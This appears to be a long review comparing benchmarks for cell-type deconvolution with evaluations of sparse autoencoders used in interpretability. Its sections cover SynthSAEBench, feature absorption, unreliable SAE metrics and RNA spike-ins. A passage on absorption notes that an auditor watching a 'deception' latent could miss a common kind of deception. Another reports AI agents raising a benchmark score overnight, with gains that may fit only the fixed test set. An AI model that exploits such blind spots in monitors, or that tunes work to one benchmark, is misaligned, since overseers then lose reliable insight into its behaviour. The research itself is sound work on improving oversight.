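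CIBERSORTx scored highest on the broad types, at 0.90. Aginome-XMU, a neural network from one of the teams, scored highest on the narrower types, at 0.76. CIBERSORTx had no overall score on these because its published reference does not cover all of them. The competition also produced improvements over published tools. For memory CD8+ T cells, immune cells that kill infected or cancerous cells, the best entrant scored 0.82, while the only published tool that covered them scored 0.40. But the organizers could not tell how much of any method's success came from its algorithm and how much from its training data.

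Correlation is a lenient score because it ignores errors that are the same in every sample. If the true shares of a cell type in three samples are 5%, 10% and 15%, estimates of 20%, 25% and 30% have a perfect correlation of 1. These estimates rank the samples correctly but are all 15 percentage points too high. The methods performed worse when White and colleagues compared different cell types within the same sample, where such errors matter.

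They also combined all the methods by averaging the ranks that each gave to the samples. This ensemble slightly outperformed the best individual method on both the broad types (a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for CIBERSORTx) and the narrower types (0.67, compared with 0.64 for Aginome-XMU). Averaging removes errors that differ from method to method, so the small gain suggests that the methods largely share their errors. White and colleagues similarly conclude that the methods do not draw on independent signals in the data, despite their different algorithms. In their own benchmark, Amblard and colleagues found that a consensus of methods did not beat the best individual ones.

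The organizers made the laboratory mixtures from RNA rather than cells, and they switched off the RNA-content corrections available in two of the published methods, so the scores do not reflect the bias towards cells that carry a lot of RNA. They also had too little RNA from neutrophils, the most common white blood cells, to include them in these mixtures. Neutrophils were the easiest cell type to predict, with 18 of the 28 methods reaching a correlation of at least 0.90, but that result comes only from computer-made mixtures.

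### Spillover and the limit of detection

A correlation doesn't show why a method fails on a particular cell type, so White and colleagues ran two further tests. The first measured spillover, which is signal from one cell type wrongly attributed to another. They ran each method on pure samples and checked its predictions for the absent cell types. To make the methods comparable, they rescaled the predictions for each cell type so that the lowest in any pure sample was 0 and the highest was 1. A spillover of 21% into memory CD4+ T cells means that the rescaled prediction for these cells averaged 0.21 in pure samples of other cell types.

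The second test measured the limit of detection. White and colleagues added each cell type to computer-made mixtures of the others at 49 levels from 0% to 40%, with ten mixtures at each level. They defined the limit as the lowest share at and above which a method's predictions differed significantly from its predictions for mixtures without that cell type.

| Cell type | Spillover from other cells (median method) | Limit of detection (best method) |
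|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | About 5% | Under 0.2% |
| Monocytes | 8% | About 1% |
| Macrophages | 12% | 8% |
| All CD4+ T cells | 16% | 6% |
| Naive CD4+ T cells | 15% | 6% |
| Memory CD4+ T cells | 21% | 22% |

The best detection limits for neutrophils and memory CD4+ T cells differ by a factor of more than 100. Even the most sensitive method in the challenge could not reliably distinguish a tissue with 10% memory CD4+ T cells from one with none, so a negative result would be very weak evidence that they were absent. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of a dangerous property in a model's activations needs to know the detection limit for that property, because an average score for the whole decomposition could hide a poor limit.

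A cell type's similarity to others seems to affect accuracy more than its rarity does. To separate the two effects, Amblard and colleagues simulated tissue that was typically only 5% fibroblasts, but in which fibroblasts were the most distinctive cell type. The methods estimated fibroblasts more accurately than any of the more common cell types.

Real limits of detection are probably higher than those in the table. The mixtures were exact weighted sums of measured profiles, not samples spiked with real cells, and they included no added measurement noise or cancer cells. The statistical test also compared groups of ten mixtures, and a difference detected between two such groups can be too small to identify in one patient.

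### Scoring components that have no labels

Unsupervised methods can also do well on simple mixtures. Gong and colleagues compared their supervised method with deconf, an unsupervised one, and both had a correlation of 0.99 on the mixtures of blood and breast tissue. For 24 samples of whole blood, they compared both methods' estimates with ordinary blood counts. The methods were about equal for neutrophils (0.72 for the supervised method and 0.71 for deconf), but deconf did much worse for lymphocytes (0.48 against 0.69) and monocytes (0.28 against 0.65).

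A third method in their comparison needed starting estimates of the proportions. When Gong and colleagues supplied the measured blood counts with a little noise added, it beat the other two, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.96. With ten times as much noise, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.74. With random starting values, they were between −0.11 and 0.29, so most of the method's apparent accuracy had come from starting close to the proportions it was supposed to estimate.

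*CDSeq*, which introduces an unsupervised method of the same name, reports that the method's error on the rat liver, brain and lung mixtures was 44% lower than that of CIBERSORT, a leading supervised method and the predecessor of CIBERSORTx. CDSeq did not keep this advantage in harder cases. When Amblard and colleagues ran it on two simulated cancer data sets, its average correlation was more than 0.4 lower for rare immune cells than for common cells.

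Their benchmark is the broadest comparison of the two approaches, with 12 supervised and eight unsupervised methods. Some work on RNA, some on chemical marks on DNA called methylation, and some on both. Supervised methods did better overall. Robust linear regression ranked first among them for both kinds of data, while the best unsupervised method varied by data set. The overall score reflects speed and consistency as well as accuracy.

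Amblard and colleagues gave both the supervised and unsupervised methods information that would not be available for a patient's sample. For the simulated data, they gave the supervised methods the reference profiles used to build the mixtures. They gave the unsupervised methods the true number of cell types. They then matched components to cell types one-to-one, choosing the matching that gave the highest correlations with the true proportions.

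Some matching of this kind is unavoidable, but it can raise the score. Suppose a method guesses the proportions of two cell types at random in 11 mixtures. On average, its first component has zero correlation with type A. The two proportions add up to one, so if the first component has a correlation of −0.3 with type A, it has a correlation of +0.3 with type B. Matching always picks the positive correlation, which raises the average score for random guesses from zero to about 0.26. Nine cell types can be matched to nine components in 362,880 ways.

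An SAE offers far more candidates to choose from. Among 100,000 latents of pure noise, the one that best tracks a label on 100 texts would typically have a correlation of about 0.4 with that label. Choosing the match on one set of samples and scoring it on another would remove the advantage of having many candidates.

Correlations above 0.9 cannot be explained by chance, but a component that combines two cell types can reach them. Suppose four samples contain 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% CD4+ T cells and 8%, 12%, 8% and 12% CD8+ T cells. A component that adds the two types together would give 18%, 32%, 38% and 52%. If we match this component to CD4+ T cells, the correlation is 0.99, even though its values are 10 percentage points too high on average because they include CD8+ T cells. The average error would reveal this problem, which is one reason to report it alongside the correlation.

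When the proportions are unknown, analysts have to name the components some other way, usually from their genes. *Computational de novo discovery of distinguishing genes for biological processes* describes a search for marker genes in the rat mixtures without using tissue labels. In one group, 99 of the genes were in a gene database, which listed 77 of them as specific to the liver. This method works well for organs because their marker genes are well known, but a cell type that nobody has described would have no such list.

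### Why are computer-made mixtures easier?

Amblard and colleagues tested their methods on seven simulated data sets, three sets of laboratory mixtures and four sets of real samples with other measurements of their cell types. For one laboratory set, they made 30 new mixtures imitating pancreatic tumours by mixing whole cells before extracting the RNA, which is closer to real tissue than mixing RNA. They compared how the methods ranked on each source, rather than how accurate they were.

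Among supervised methods on RNA, robust linear regression and WISP were among the best on all three sources, though some others, including CIBERSORT, changed rank considerably. The comparison of unsupervised methods on RNA is nearly uninformative because only two of the five ran successfully on every real data set. Simulations can therefore help an analyst choose a supervised method, but there is little evidence that they help with unsupervised ones. A stable ranking also doesn't show that methods are as accurate on real data as in simulations, since every method could get worse by a similar amount.

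Deconvolution methods are probably less accurate on real samples than on simulated mixtures. Researchers usually simulate a mixture by multiplying cell-type profiles by proportions, which is the same formula that the algorithm assumes, so the test cannot show whether real tissue departs from it. The reference also tends to fit simulated mixtures unusually well. Vathrakokoili Pournara, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *CATD*, built mixtures from half of the cells in a single-cell data set and used the other half to build the reference. In a hospital, the reference would normally come from other patients and often from another laboratory, and results were sensitive to the choice of reference in their comparison of 31 methods.

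Simulated noise can also be too simple. *A benchmark for RNA-seq deconvolution analysis under dynamic testing environments* (Jin and Liu, 2021) compared three common noise models against real blood data. Only the negative binomial model reproduced the pattern in which weakly expressed genes are the least reliable. The ranking of the 11 deconvolution methods tested changed with the type of noise, so a benchmark with unrealistic noise could lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

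Jin and Liu found that the proportions mattered even more. In one set of simulations, they chose proportions that made the cell types vary as independently as possible. In another, they used proportions from real blood, in which a few cell types dominate most samples. With five cell types and independent proportions, eight methods achieved a correlation of at least 0.95 and an average error of at most 5 percentage points. With realistic proportions, only two of the eight did. With seven or more cell types in realistic proportions, no method had a correlation above 0.9.

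One of those eight methods, LinSeed, is unsupervised. In realistic mixtures of ten cell types, its estimates for neutrophils were wrong by at least 36 percentage points on average. This fits the identifiability conditions, which require sufficiently varied samples. Amblard and colleagues also found that every unsupervised method did worse when they made the samples' compositions more similar, and when they used 30 samples instead of 120.

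Jin and Liu point out that most laboratory mixtures also use nearly independent proportions, and warn that this could make the results too optimistic. The early mixtures of distinct tissues were therefore easy to deconvolve, because both the tissues and their proportions were unusually distinct.

More realistic simulations do not always give worse results. White and colleagues built additional mixtures from single-cell measurements of breast and colorectal tumours to test whether methods trained mostly on healthy cells would still work. CIBERSORTx averaged a correlation of 0.74 on the tumour cells and 0.79 on the healthy ones, with no consistent decline across cell types. However, the tumour data lacked some of the subtypes that are hardest to tell apart, which may have made the remaining cells easier to identify.

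### When a cell type is missing from the reference

In all these tests, the supervised methods had a reference that covered the cell types they were scored on. In practice, a reference built from single-cell sequencing can lack a cell type that is common in the bulk sample, because breaking up the tissue for sequencing destroys fragile cells such as fat cells.

Suppose type A has the profile (10, 0, 0), type B has (0, 10, 0), and type C, which is missing from the reference, has (8, 0, 6). A sample with 40% A, 40% B and 20% C measures (5.6, 4, 1.2). With only A and B in the reference, the best non-negative fit is 56% A and 40% B, so most of C's signal is attributed to A. The residual, or unexplained part of the measurement, is (0, 0, 1.2). Across many samples, it would be proportional to the share of C. But it contains only the part of C's signal that A's profile cannot fit. If C's profile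 were (9.9, 0, 1.4), the residual would shrink to (0, 0, 0.28). An SAE without a latent for some feature has the same problem, because latents with similar directions can absorb the feature's signal.

*Benchmarking of cell type deconvolution pipelines for transcriptomics data* removed one cell type at a time from the reference. In a later, larger test, *Missing cell types in single-cell references impact deconvolution of bulk data* (Ivich, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) removed up to four and ran three supervised methods on 1,000 simulated mixtures. The estimates for the remaining cell types became less accurate with each removal. The decline was about the same whether the missing cells were distinctive or similar to others.

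They then applied NMF to the residuals to look for the missing cell types. When the missing types were distinctive, each one matched a single NMF component, whose amounts correlated strongly with the true proportions. When the missing types were similar, such as different kinds of T cell, the components mixed them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever types were missing, but the cause was easier to discover when they were distinctive.

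Recovery was also weaker under realistic conditions. In simulated fat tissue, the reference lacked fat cells and mesothelial cells, which made up more than half of the mixture. The components still tracked the missing cells to some extent, but less well than in mixtures with random proportions, and adding noise weakened the relationship further. NMF cannot separate noise from the signal of a missing cell type, since both end up in the residual. Ivich and colleagues also had to know how many cell types were missing, because they always used one more component than that number.

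Their best evidence from real tissue comes from eight ovarian tumours. For each tumour they had one bulk measurement of intact tissue and one of tissue that had been broken up, which should have destroyed the fat cells. They ran NMF on the residuals from both, and one of the four components differed significantly between the intact and broken-up tissue. The difference disappeared when they added a fat-cell profile to the reference. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they had predicted which profile would remove the difference. But they already suspected fat cells, and an analysis of the component's genes did not clearly point to that cell type.

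Amblard and colleagues also removed a cell type from the reference and found that overall scores barely changed. The two results are compatible because they removed only one cell type and their overall score includes speed and consistency. A review, *Integration of Bulk and Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Analyses in Biomedicine*, still lists missing cell types as an unsolved problem in deconvolution, particularly when they resemble cells in the reference.

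*Discovering reference-missing cell types in bulk transcriptomics* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeconX, a method designed to work without knowing how many cell types are missing. It builds a new profile from the residuals, adds it to the reference, and repeats until it finds nothing new. In most simulations it estimated a single missing cell type well, and correcting the reference also improved the estimates for the other cells. In the ovarian tumours, its estimates of fat cells had a rank correlation of 0.94 with those from a complete reference, but were consistently too high.

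DeconX failed on regulatory T cells, which closely resemble other CD4+ T cells, and its estimates for them were negatively related to the true values. In 13 simulated cases with zero to three missing cell types, it stopped at the right number of missing types only 69% of the time, even though Fan and colleagues had chosen the thresholds that gave the best result on those same cases.

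## What do synthetic activations with known features show?

Interpretability researchers make known mixtures by building synthetic activations from chosen directions, then check whether an SAE finds those directions. As with simulated tissue mixtures, the outcome depends on how difficult the researchers make the mixtures.

In an early test, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, built vectors from twice as many random directions as dimensions. A simple SAE recovered nearly all the directions, even with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the vectors well but recovered the directions poorly. The same method gave different results on a small language model, which suggested that the toy data lacked something important.

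### A harder benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with several complications that researchers expect in real networks. Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. A typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

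To make an activation, the generator draws a normally distributed random number for each feature, and the feature is active if its number exceeds that feature's threshold. Thresholds range from 0.25 for the most common feature, which is active 40% of the time, to 3.29 for the rarest, which is active 0.05% of the time. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to appear together.

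The generator then applies a hierarchy that arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one feature at the top and three further levels of 4, 16 and 64 features. A child feature can be active only when its parent is, and a parent can have only one active child. For example, "golden retriever" and "poodle" could both be children of "dog". Finally, the generator gives each active feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5 and scaled by the strength of its parent. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset. About 34 features are active on average.

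The benchmark has two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. It pairs latents with true features one-to-one so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity across pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score around 0.15, because there are so many true directions that one is always close to any random direction.

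The other score, F1, measures whether the latents are active in the right samples. It treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it in direction. Precision P is the share of samples with the latent active in which the feature is also active, recall R is the share of samples with the feature active in which the latent is also active, and F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R). If a feature is active in 100 samples and its latent in 120, with 90 in common, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82.

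### Which designs recover the features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model presumably also has fewer latents than the model has features. About 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per sample, so the table shows SAEs with an average of 25 active latents. The numbers come from the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*.

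| SAE design | How it chooses the active latents | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalty on the sum of the amounts | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| BatchTopK | Largest amounts across a batch of samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK, with several nested dictionaries | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
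| Matching pursuit | One at a time, by fit to what is still unexplained | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Anyone choosing by explained variance would have picked matching pursuit, which has the worst F1, and ranked Matryoshka fourth out of five.

Supervised probes scored higher than even the Matryoshka SAE, with an average F1 of 0.974 compared with 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. Each probe compares one weighted sum of the 768 numbers with a threshold. Their high F1 shows that the activations contain information that a simple method can extract but the SAEs partly miss. The probes had the advantage of true labels and of thresholds chosen to maximize F1. Studies of language models have also found that SAEs do worse than supervised probes.

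### Feature absorption

SAEs have particular trouble with hierarchical features. In feature absorption, the latent for a general feature stops activating when a more specific feature is present, because the specific feature's latent then represents both features.

Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1 when a text mentions a golden retriever. The correct decomposition uses two latents. But if the SAE learns a second latent halfway between the two directions, that latent can rebuild the activation alone, and the dog latent only needs to respond to other dogs. As with the fused latent for blue squares, reconstruction is perfect either way, but the sparsity objective favours the wrong version. (Unlike fusion, absorption doesn't even need extra latents.)

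If one dog in five is a golden retriever, the dog latent's recall drops to 80% and its F1 to 0.89. The golden retriever latent activates when it should, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true one. An auditor who monitors a deception latent could similarly miss a common kind of deception that has its own latent.

When BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs used 20 active latents instead of 25, their F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.82. Decode Research attributes the improvement to absorption, which lets an SAE account for the same features with fewer active latents.

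The Matryoshka design counteracts absorption by training nested dictionaries. The first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as do the first 512, the first 2,048 and the full 4,096. If the dog latent is among the first 128 and the golden retriever latent is not, the dog latent has to respond to golden retrievers too, since nothing else in the small dictionary can account for them. This constraint makes the overall reconstruction slightly worse, which helps explain why the design's explained variance looks unimpressive.

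### When the dictionary is too small

A dictionary with too few latents produces another kind of error. Suppose an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B, and B is present in 30% of the activations that contain A. If both features have strength 1, the average activation containing A is A + 0.3B, so A's latent gives the lowest squared error when it represents that blend. The squared error from B falls from 0.30 to 0.21, but the latent no longer represents A alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing "hedging".

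A follow-up test estimated how much hedging limits the scores. A decoder was given the exact activity of the true features, so it only had to learn 4,096 directions by minimizing reconstruction error. It reached an MCC of about 0.87. More than half of the best SAE's shortfall from a perfect MCC may therefore come from the small dictionary and the training objective, which better detection alone would not fix.

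A larger dictionary does not automatically help. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature, on a variant of the benchmark. In the JumpReLU SAEs, about half the latents never became active, and the MCC was only 0.48. A modified training procedure that repeatedly restarted inactive latents raised the MCC to 0.86. Some of the failures that researchers blame on SAEs as a method may therefore come from the training procedure.

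Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see recovery with a small dictionary as the problem to solve rather than an unfair condition. This seems reasonable, since an auditor cannot know whether a dictionary is large enough.

### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Matching pursuit gives the clearest example of good reconstruction without correct features. It selects the latent that best aligns with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

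To see why matching pursuit reconstructed so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and are harder to distinguish. With more overlap, explained variance fell for the other designs, as expected, but rose for matching pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

The method can reconstruct much of the data without having learned anything about it, because a dictionary with many latents relative to the number of dimensions always contains one that happens to align with whatever remains to be reconstructed. By a rough calculation, 25 rounds of matching pursuit with 4,096 random directions would account for about two thirds of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, but less than a third in 768.

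The effect on the learned directions is less certain. In runs by Vafaii and colleagues, matching pursuit's MCC fell only from 0.71 in 1,536 dimensions to 0.68 in 256, and BatchTopK scored 0.49 in 256 dimensions. With a full-sized dictionary, matching pursuit reached 0.81 and beat the untuned versions of the other common designs. Its poor result in the table therefore depends partly on dictionary size and training details.

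### Do the usual benchmarks track the truth?

Nobody can calculate MCC or F1 for a language model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *SAEBench* (2025) brought many of these together and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. In an audit published in May, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the measures:

- Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept, such as the language of a text. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one uses 113.
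- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender. It then deletes the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the recognition of that class more than others.
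- Automated interpretation asks one language model to describe a latent and another to predict from the description when the latent will be active.
- RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others.

Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2b, changing only the random seed of the evaluation, so any variation in the scores was noise in the measure. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean score for the newer version of sparse probing, 4% for SCR and 39% for TPP. SCR and TPP were run at their usual setting of ten deleted latents. If two SAEs are evaluated once each, their scores have to differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is reliable. That is 0.004 for the newer sparse probing with one latent and 0.031 for SCR.

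A measure can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also compared scores with the known truth, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench-16k. Sparse probing did reasonably well on single features common enough for the SAEs to learn, where its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.76, depending on how many latents the probe could use. It was less useful for telling good SAEs apart, because when the probe could use 16 latents, nearly all of them exceeded 99% accuracy while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

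TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 when ten latents were deleted but −0.64 when 500 were, so at the higher setting better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with ten deleted, a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and activity, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL on synthetic activations, since both need real language.

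The third test followed four SAEs for Gemma-2-2b as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP both fell during training, as if the SAEs were getting worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting. Over the same period, the SAEs' reconstruction and sparse probing scores improved. The SAEs may still have lost some useful property, but SCR and TPP had already failed the comparison with known features. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both metrics.

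The remaining measures also have limitations. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent kept its activity but received another latent's direction, the scores for sparse probing and automated interpretation did not change beyond noise. These measures can show that a latent is active at the right times, but not whether its direction is correct. When Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

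The audit's comparison with the truth is limited because it uses synthetic features. If a language model organizes its features differently, a measure that works on the benchmark could fail on the model. Chanin accepts this. The failures of SCR and TPP are more convincing because they also appeared on Gemma-2-2b.

### An AI agent improves the score

Noisy measures make it hard to tell whether progress on synthetic data carries over to language models. In March 2026, one of the benchmark's creators asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k and left it running in a loop overnight. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE and reported the result. By morning, F1 had risen from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional human suggestions, it reached 0.97, about the same as the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

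Some of the ideas came from the researcher or existing code, but the agent found others by itself. It adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper so that the encoder makes a first estimate, computes what the reconstruction missed, and corrects the estimate. Too many corrections raised explained variance but made the latents match the true features less closely, much as in matching pursuit.

Another researcher's agents independently reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which tests each active latent and switches it off if it is unnecessary for the reconstruction. This exceeds the probes' score of 0.97, so that score is not an upper limit. A probe uses a single weighted sum and cannot account for which overlapping features are also present. Vafaii and colleagues proved that, for nearly all dictionaries in a simple model, no encoder of this kind can compute the exact probability that a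 feature is active.

These gains might be partly specific to the benchmark. The agents kept whatever raised the score on one fixed set of features. They could also try far more ideas than a person would, which makes it easier to select changes that help only on that set. Early attempts to use the new encoder on language models were inconclusive. The encoder seemed to break the SAE at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and at a weaker setting any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. Testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

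Vafaii and colleagues provided stronger evidence in October 2026 with a different method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. It estimates the active latents in repeated steps, and latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the same part of the activation. It also adjusts training so that rare features don't learn more slowly than common ones. With 16,384 latents on synthetic data, it reached an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for the best tuned alternative. (Its F1 scores are not comparable with the agents', because Vafaii and colleagues calculated them differently.)

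BeFOND also did better on Gemma-2-2b. With about 524,000 latents, it identified concepts from a single latent with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best alternative trained on the same amount of data, and scored 0.827 compared with 0.748 on RAVEL. These differences are well above the noise that Chanin measured, although the methods were closer when the probe could use five latents.

Synthetic scores may not predict performance on language models, even though one method did well on both. Vafaii and colleagues also tested an older iterative method, which had an F1 of 0.85 on synthetic data, compared with 0.45 for BatchTopK, or 0.68 after tuning. On Gemma-2-2b, BatchTopK did better, scoring 0.748 on RAVEL compared with 0.685 for the older method.

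### How much does failure or success prove?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. Synthetic data satisfies this assumption by construction, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, where the assumption may be false.

The argument holds only if the task is solvable. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, checked this on simpler synthetic data with up to 10,000 features. They trained each method on some combinations of features and tested it on unseen ones. They gave one algorithm the true feature directions and had it search for the best sparse amounts for each activation separately. From its output, they could tell correctly about 97% of the time whether a chosen feature was strongly active. When they gave the same algorithm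 the directions that an SAE had learned, it did little better than the SAE's own encoder, which suggests that the SAE's main problem was its dictionary of directions.

Knowing the directions is a large advantage, however. When the algorithm also had to learn them, it worked up to about 500 features, but at 10,000 its MCC fell to around 0.3. The result with known directions therefore shows that the amounts can be recovered from the right dictionary, but not that a practical method can learn that dictionary. For SynthSAEBench, the later results of the agents and BeFOND are better evidence that SAEs had room to improve.

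The argument also requires that the synthetic data be no harder than the real data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go. If their synthetic features are more crowded than a real model's, an SAE could fail their test and still work on the model. The settings matter a great deal, since Korznikov and colleagues used different synthetic data and found that SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. Failure is therefore strong evidence against a method only if it persists across a plausible range of settings. SAEs did still fall short of perfect recovery when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap, correlations, firing rates and hierarchy.

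They also conclude that the bottleneck is SAEs rather than the assumption that features are directions. The benchmark shows that SAEs would have problems even if this assumption were true, but it cannot show whether the assumption is true of language models, so the assumption could also be wrong.

A method's success on synthetic activations is weaker evidence than its failure. As with simulated tissue, the generator uses the formula the method assumes, so the test can't reveal features that lie on curves or other structure nobody thought to include. The benchmark does reproduce several patterns from language models, including the good performance of Matryoshka SAEs despite mediocre reconstruction and the gap between SAEs and supervised probes. This makes it more plausible as a model of the real problem, but data with quite different features might produce the same patterns.

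### Networks with known internals

Synthetic activations also don't come from a network that computes anything, so they cannot show whether a network uses the components an SAE finds. Some researchers therefore study networks whose internal workings they partly know.

A compiled transformer is a network whose weights a program generates from a short piece of code. The researcher knows what each part computes and where it stores the result, and can check both the components and how the network uses them. But a compiler can give every variable its own dimensions, which leaves no superposition to undo, and the weights don't resemble those of a trained network. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of semi-synthetic transformers, is meant to be more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that it is designed to test methods for finding circuits, the chains of computation inside a network, and does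 not directly apply to SAEs.

Board-game models are closer to language models because they learn from data. Researchers train a network on the moves of many chess or Othello games. The moves determine the position, so the researchers know what is on every square after each move. They can check whether any latent is active exactly when, for example, a white knight is on a particular square. Chanin cites a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that evaluated SAEs on Othello and chess models in this way.

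However, the known truth here describes the board, and the network may represent the board differently. It could record whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. An SAE that found this feature correctly would score badly against a list of black and white pieces. The list is also incomplete, since a latent that matches no square might represent a threat or a plan. A poor match could therefore mean that the SAE failed or that the researchers looked for the wrong features. A good match is still informative, because the network was not trained to make its activations sparse sums.

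## What does a spike-in measure, and can one be made for a language model?

Synthetic activations and board games replace the system of interest with one that researchers understand better. A spike-in keeps the real system and adds a known amount of a known ingredient. Researchers still don't know what else the sample contains, but they know how much the addition should change the result.

Suppose a method reports 5 units of an ingredient in a sample whose true content nobody knows. A researcher adds 10 units of the same ingredient and measures again. If the reading rises to 15, the method responds fully to the ingredient in this sample. If it rises only to 10, the method registers half of what it should, and the original reading of 5 probably stands for 10 units. Chemists call this calculation standard addition. With a first reading of S₀, a second reading of S₁ and an added amount of Δ,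 the original amount is

c = ΔS₀ ÷ (S₁ − S₀)

The formula gives the wrong amount if part of the reading comes from something other than the ingredient. If spillover adds 2 units to both readings, they become 7 and 12, and the formula gives 14 units although the true amount is still 10. A spike-in can therefore show how strongly a method responds to an ingredient against a realistic background, but detecting a constant false signal requires a sample without the ingredient.

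The calculation also assumes that the method responds to the added ingredient exactly as it does to the natural one. Biologists have found this hard to guarantee even for a simple molecule.

### Synthetic RNA in known amounts

Biologists commonly use spike-ins from the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). The consortium made the RNA from artificial DNA and the genes of two microbes so that it could be distinguished from human or animal RNA. Each molecule ends in a run of adenines, so the many laboratory protocols that capture natural messenger RNA by its adenine tail can capture the spike-ins too.

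Jiang, Schlesinger and colleagues (2011), in *Synthetic spike-in standards for RNA-seq experiments*, tested an early set of 96 controls whose concentrations spanned about a million-fold range. When they sequenced the controls alone, less than 0.01% of the reads (the short sequences that the machine reports) matched the human genome. Background RNA also had little effect on the controls' counts, which were almost the same (a correlation above 0.98) whether the controls were sequenced alone or made up only 1% or 2% of a sample of fly or human RNA.

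Plotting reads against the amount added, both on logarithmic scales, gives a dose-response line. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the amount doubles the reads. Jiang and colleagues measured a slope of 0.95, which they regard as linear. The difference from 1 is small for most purposes, but over the full millionfold range of RNA amounts, reads would increase only about 500,000-fold.

The low end of the line shows the limit of detection. Six of the 96 controls never appeared when Jiang and colleagues sequenced the set alone. Five were among the rarest, with at most 2.5 molecules in every 10 million, so sequencing could easily have missed them by chance. The sixth, with 8.3 molecules in every 10 million, should have had a more than 99% chance of appearing. It was one of the shortest controls, and a step that selects molecules by size may have removed it even though it was abundant enough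 to detect.

Jiang and colleagues also used the line to convert reads into numbers of molecules. They estimated that 44% of the kinds of RNA detected in cultured fly cells were present at less than about one copy per cell. The conversion is less reliable for some molecules than for others, because the controls deviated from the line in ways that depended on their length and chemical composition. These deviations recurred from one sample to the next, so comparing the same RNA across samples was more accurate than comparing different RNAs within a sample.

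The standard set now has 92 controls. According to *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling*, they form four groups of 23, which suppliers combine into two mixes. The ratios of the four groups' amounts between the first mix and the second are 4:1, 1:2, 1:1.5 and 1:1. A laboratory that adds a different mix to each of two samples has three known differences to find and one group with no difference.

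### When the spike-in does not behave like natural RNA

*Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* (Risso, Ngai and colleagues, 2014) sets out two conditions for using spike-ins to correct other measurements. The biological difference under study must not affect the spike-in counts, and technical disturbances must affect spike-ins and natural genes in the same way. The paper reports that spike-ins had problems meeting both conditions.

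In a large benchmark comparing a general human RNA sample with one from the brain, the ERCC controls consistently received a larger share of the reads in the brain sample. In a zebrafish experiment, they received a larger share in treated fish than in untreated fish. *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* reports a similar problem in cells from three people, where the counts of the controls varied from person to person.

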